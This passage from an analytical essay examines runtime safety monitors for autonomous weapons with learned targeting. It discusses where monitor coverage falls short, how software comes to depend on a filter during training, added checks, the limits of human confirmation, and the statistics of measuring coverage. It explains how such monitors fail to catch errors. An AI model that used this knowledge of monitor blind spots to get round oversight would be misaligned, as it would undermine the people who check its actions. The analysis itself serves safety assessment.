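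The opposite problem arises if the monitor corrects the software's actions during training without any penalty. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that software can depend on the filter and perform badly without it. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents with different kinds of runtime assurance or none, then tested them with it on and off. They conclude that training with runtime assurance always carries a risk of dependence. Switching off a weapon's monitor is then more dangerous, because the software may never have learned to stay within the limits by itself.

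Developers still have good reason to train with a monitor, because it prevents accidents during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training this way need not reduce the performance the software can eventually reach. The theorem doesn't address coverage, so a developer would still have to measure how the training affected it.

### What wider checks add and what they cost

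Engineers could try to raise coverage by checking more than place and time. In the opening illustration, suppose misidentification accounts for 0.004 of the uncovered 0.007, and surrender, disproportionate harm and the other causes account for the remaining 0.003. A check that caught every misidentification would raise coverage to 70% and lower the total to about 1 in 330.

| Remedy | What it could add | What it takes from simplicity |
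|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Blocks some errors in conditions unlike the training data | Needs a statistical or learned model |
| Independent sensors | Block errors that only one sensor makes | Need software to match objects between sensors |
| Narrower target types | Leave fewer objects to confuse with targets | Little, if a simple measurement identifies the type |
| Human confirmation | Blocks some errors of every kind visible to the operator | Needs a radio link, a display and time |

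**Unfamiliar inputs.** *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) is part of the research on detecting when operational data differ from the training data. A weapon trained in snow could use such a detector to hold fire in a dusty town. But an ordinary-looking image can also mislead the software, as the truck with the raised boom might on a clear day. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model never represented. If the software has no category for people who are surrendering, a more accurate confidence score for "soldier" will not help them.

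Some researchers have proved guarantees for monitors that rely on perception. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) proves that its monitor does not overstate the probability of staying safe if the model of the system errs on the side of caution and the estimates of the system's current state come with accurate probabilities. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated water tanks, whose state is easier to define than a person's legal status.

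In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate a minimum probability of safety in one environment, then use data from a new environment to estimate how likely the calculation is to still apply. A result might be "with 90% confidence, the system is safe at least 99% of the time". This is better justified than reusing the old figure, but it requires data from the new environment, which an armed force may not have before a war begins.

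*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the objects a camera system and a laser-scanner system detect near a vehicle, and raises an alarm if the two lists disagree. Engineers could probably verify the comparison. However, learned software produces both lists, the researchers had to set the thresholds for agreement by experiment, and they tested the monitor only on a model car in a laboratory. The monitor would also raise no alarm if both systems made the same mistake, such as identifying a surveyor's tripod as a mortar.

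*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that perception software report "unknown" when observations are missing or too uncertain, so that later stages do not treat a guess as a fact. A monitor could then apply the rule "block if unknown", which is easy to verify but would add false interventions and could not catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

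As with the camera software on a geofenced weapon, developers should allow these added checks to block attacks but never to authorize them, so that the proven limits still hold. If a learned check stopped half of the misidentifications, the total in the illustration would fall from 0.007 to 0.005, though developers would need tests to support that figure.

A weapon that attacks only air-defence radars can use a monitor that compares a signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a fixed list. Few civilian objects transmit such signals, so the weapon should misidentify targets much less often than one that attacks trucks. The drawback is mostly military, because the weapon can attack far fewer things. An enemy could still put a transmitter on a school roof, and people near a real radar would remain at risk.

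A human operator who must confirm each attack can recognise raised hands, notice a bus queue and judge whether the attack is worth the harm. If operators rejected 90% of the wrongful attacks that the monitor does not cover, the total would fall to about 0.0007. If they rejected only half, it would be about 0.0035. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and trusted a wrong label, so assuming a 90% rejection rate would require evidence from operators working under realistic pressure. Jamming can also cut the link to the operator, and a weapon that needs approval for every attack is no longer autonomous as the term is used here.

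### Useful assurance or false comfort

The case for a partial bound is that it protects people. In the illustration, the monitor reduces the probability of a covered strike from 1 in 333 to about 1 in 77,000, which matters a great deal to people in a village just outside the boundary. In the simulated car, the monitor reduced crashes for all five versions of the driving software at every traffic level, although the monitor's braking could not cause a crash in that experiment. A proven boundary also lets testers concentrate on what can go wrong inside it.

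People may mistakenly apply the figure to the whole weapon, whose total rate of wrongful engagements is more than 500 times higher. Commanders who feel reassured may also use the weapon more. In the illustration, 43% more attacks would bring the expected number of wrongful engagements back to its level without the monitor. Missing information can create the same false confidence. Kekatos and colleagues argue that having no monitor is better than having one that treats missing reports as good news, and their own system reports "unknown" instead.

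A partial bound seems worth having if everyone who relies on it also sees the figure for the failures it excludes. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting undetected failures per attempt alongside the share of failures the monitor misses, and stating which kinds of failure the tests included. Terrosi and colleagues add that assessors must retest the complete system after every change to the learned component. This makes runtime assurance less appealing for learned software, because retraining can change the monitor's coverage even though the monitor's proof still holds.

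Measuring high coverage also takes many trials. To show that a monitor covers at least 99.2% of wrongful engagements, testers would need to see it block about 375 in a row. If 1 in 100 attacks would be wrongful without the monitor, that takes about 37,500 trials. This is more than the roughly 30,000 failure-free trials needed to show directly that the complete weapon's rate of wrongful attacks is at most 1 in 10,000. Developers could produce failures faster by planting faults in the targeting software, but Popov and Strigini warn that a monitor's coverage of planted faults may be unrelated to its coverage of real ones.
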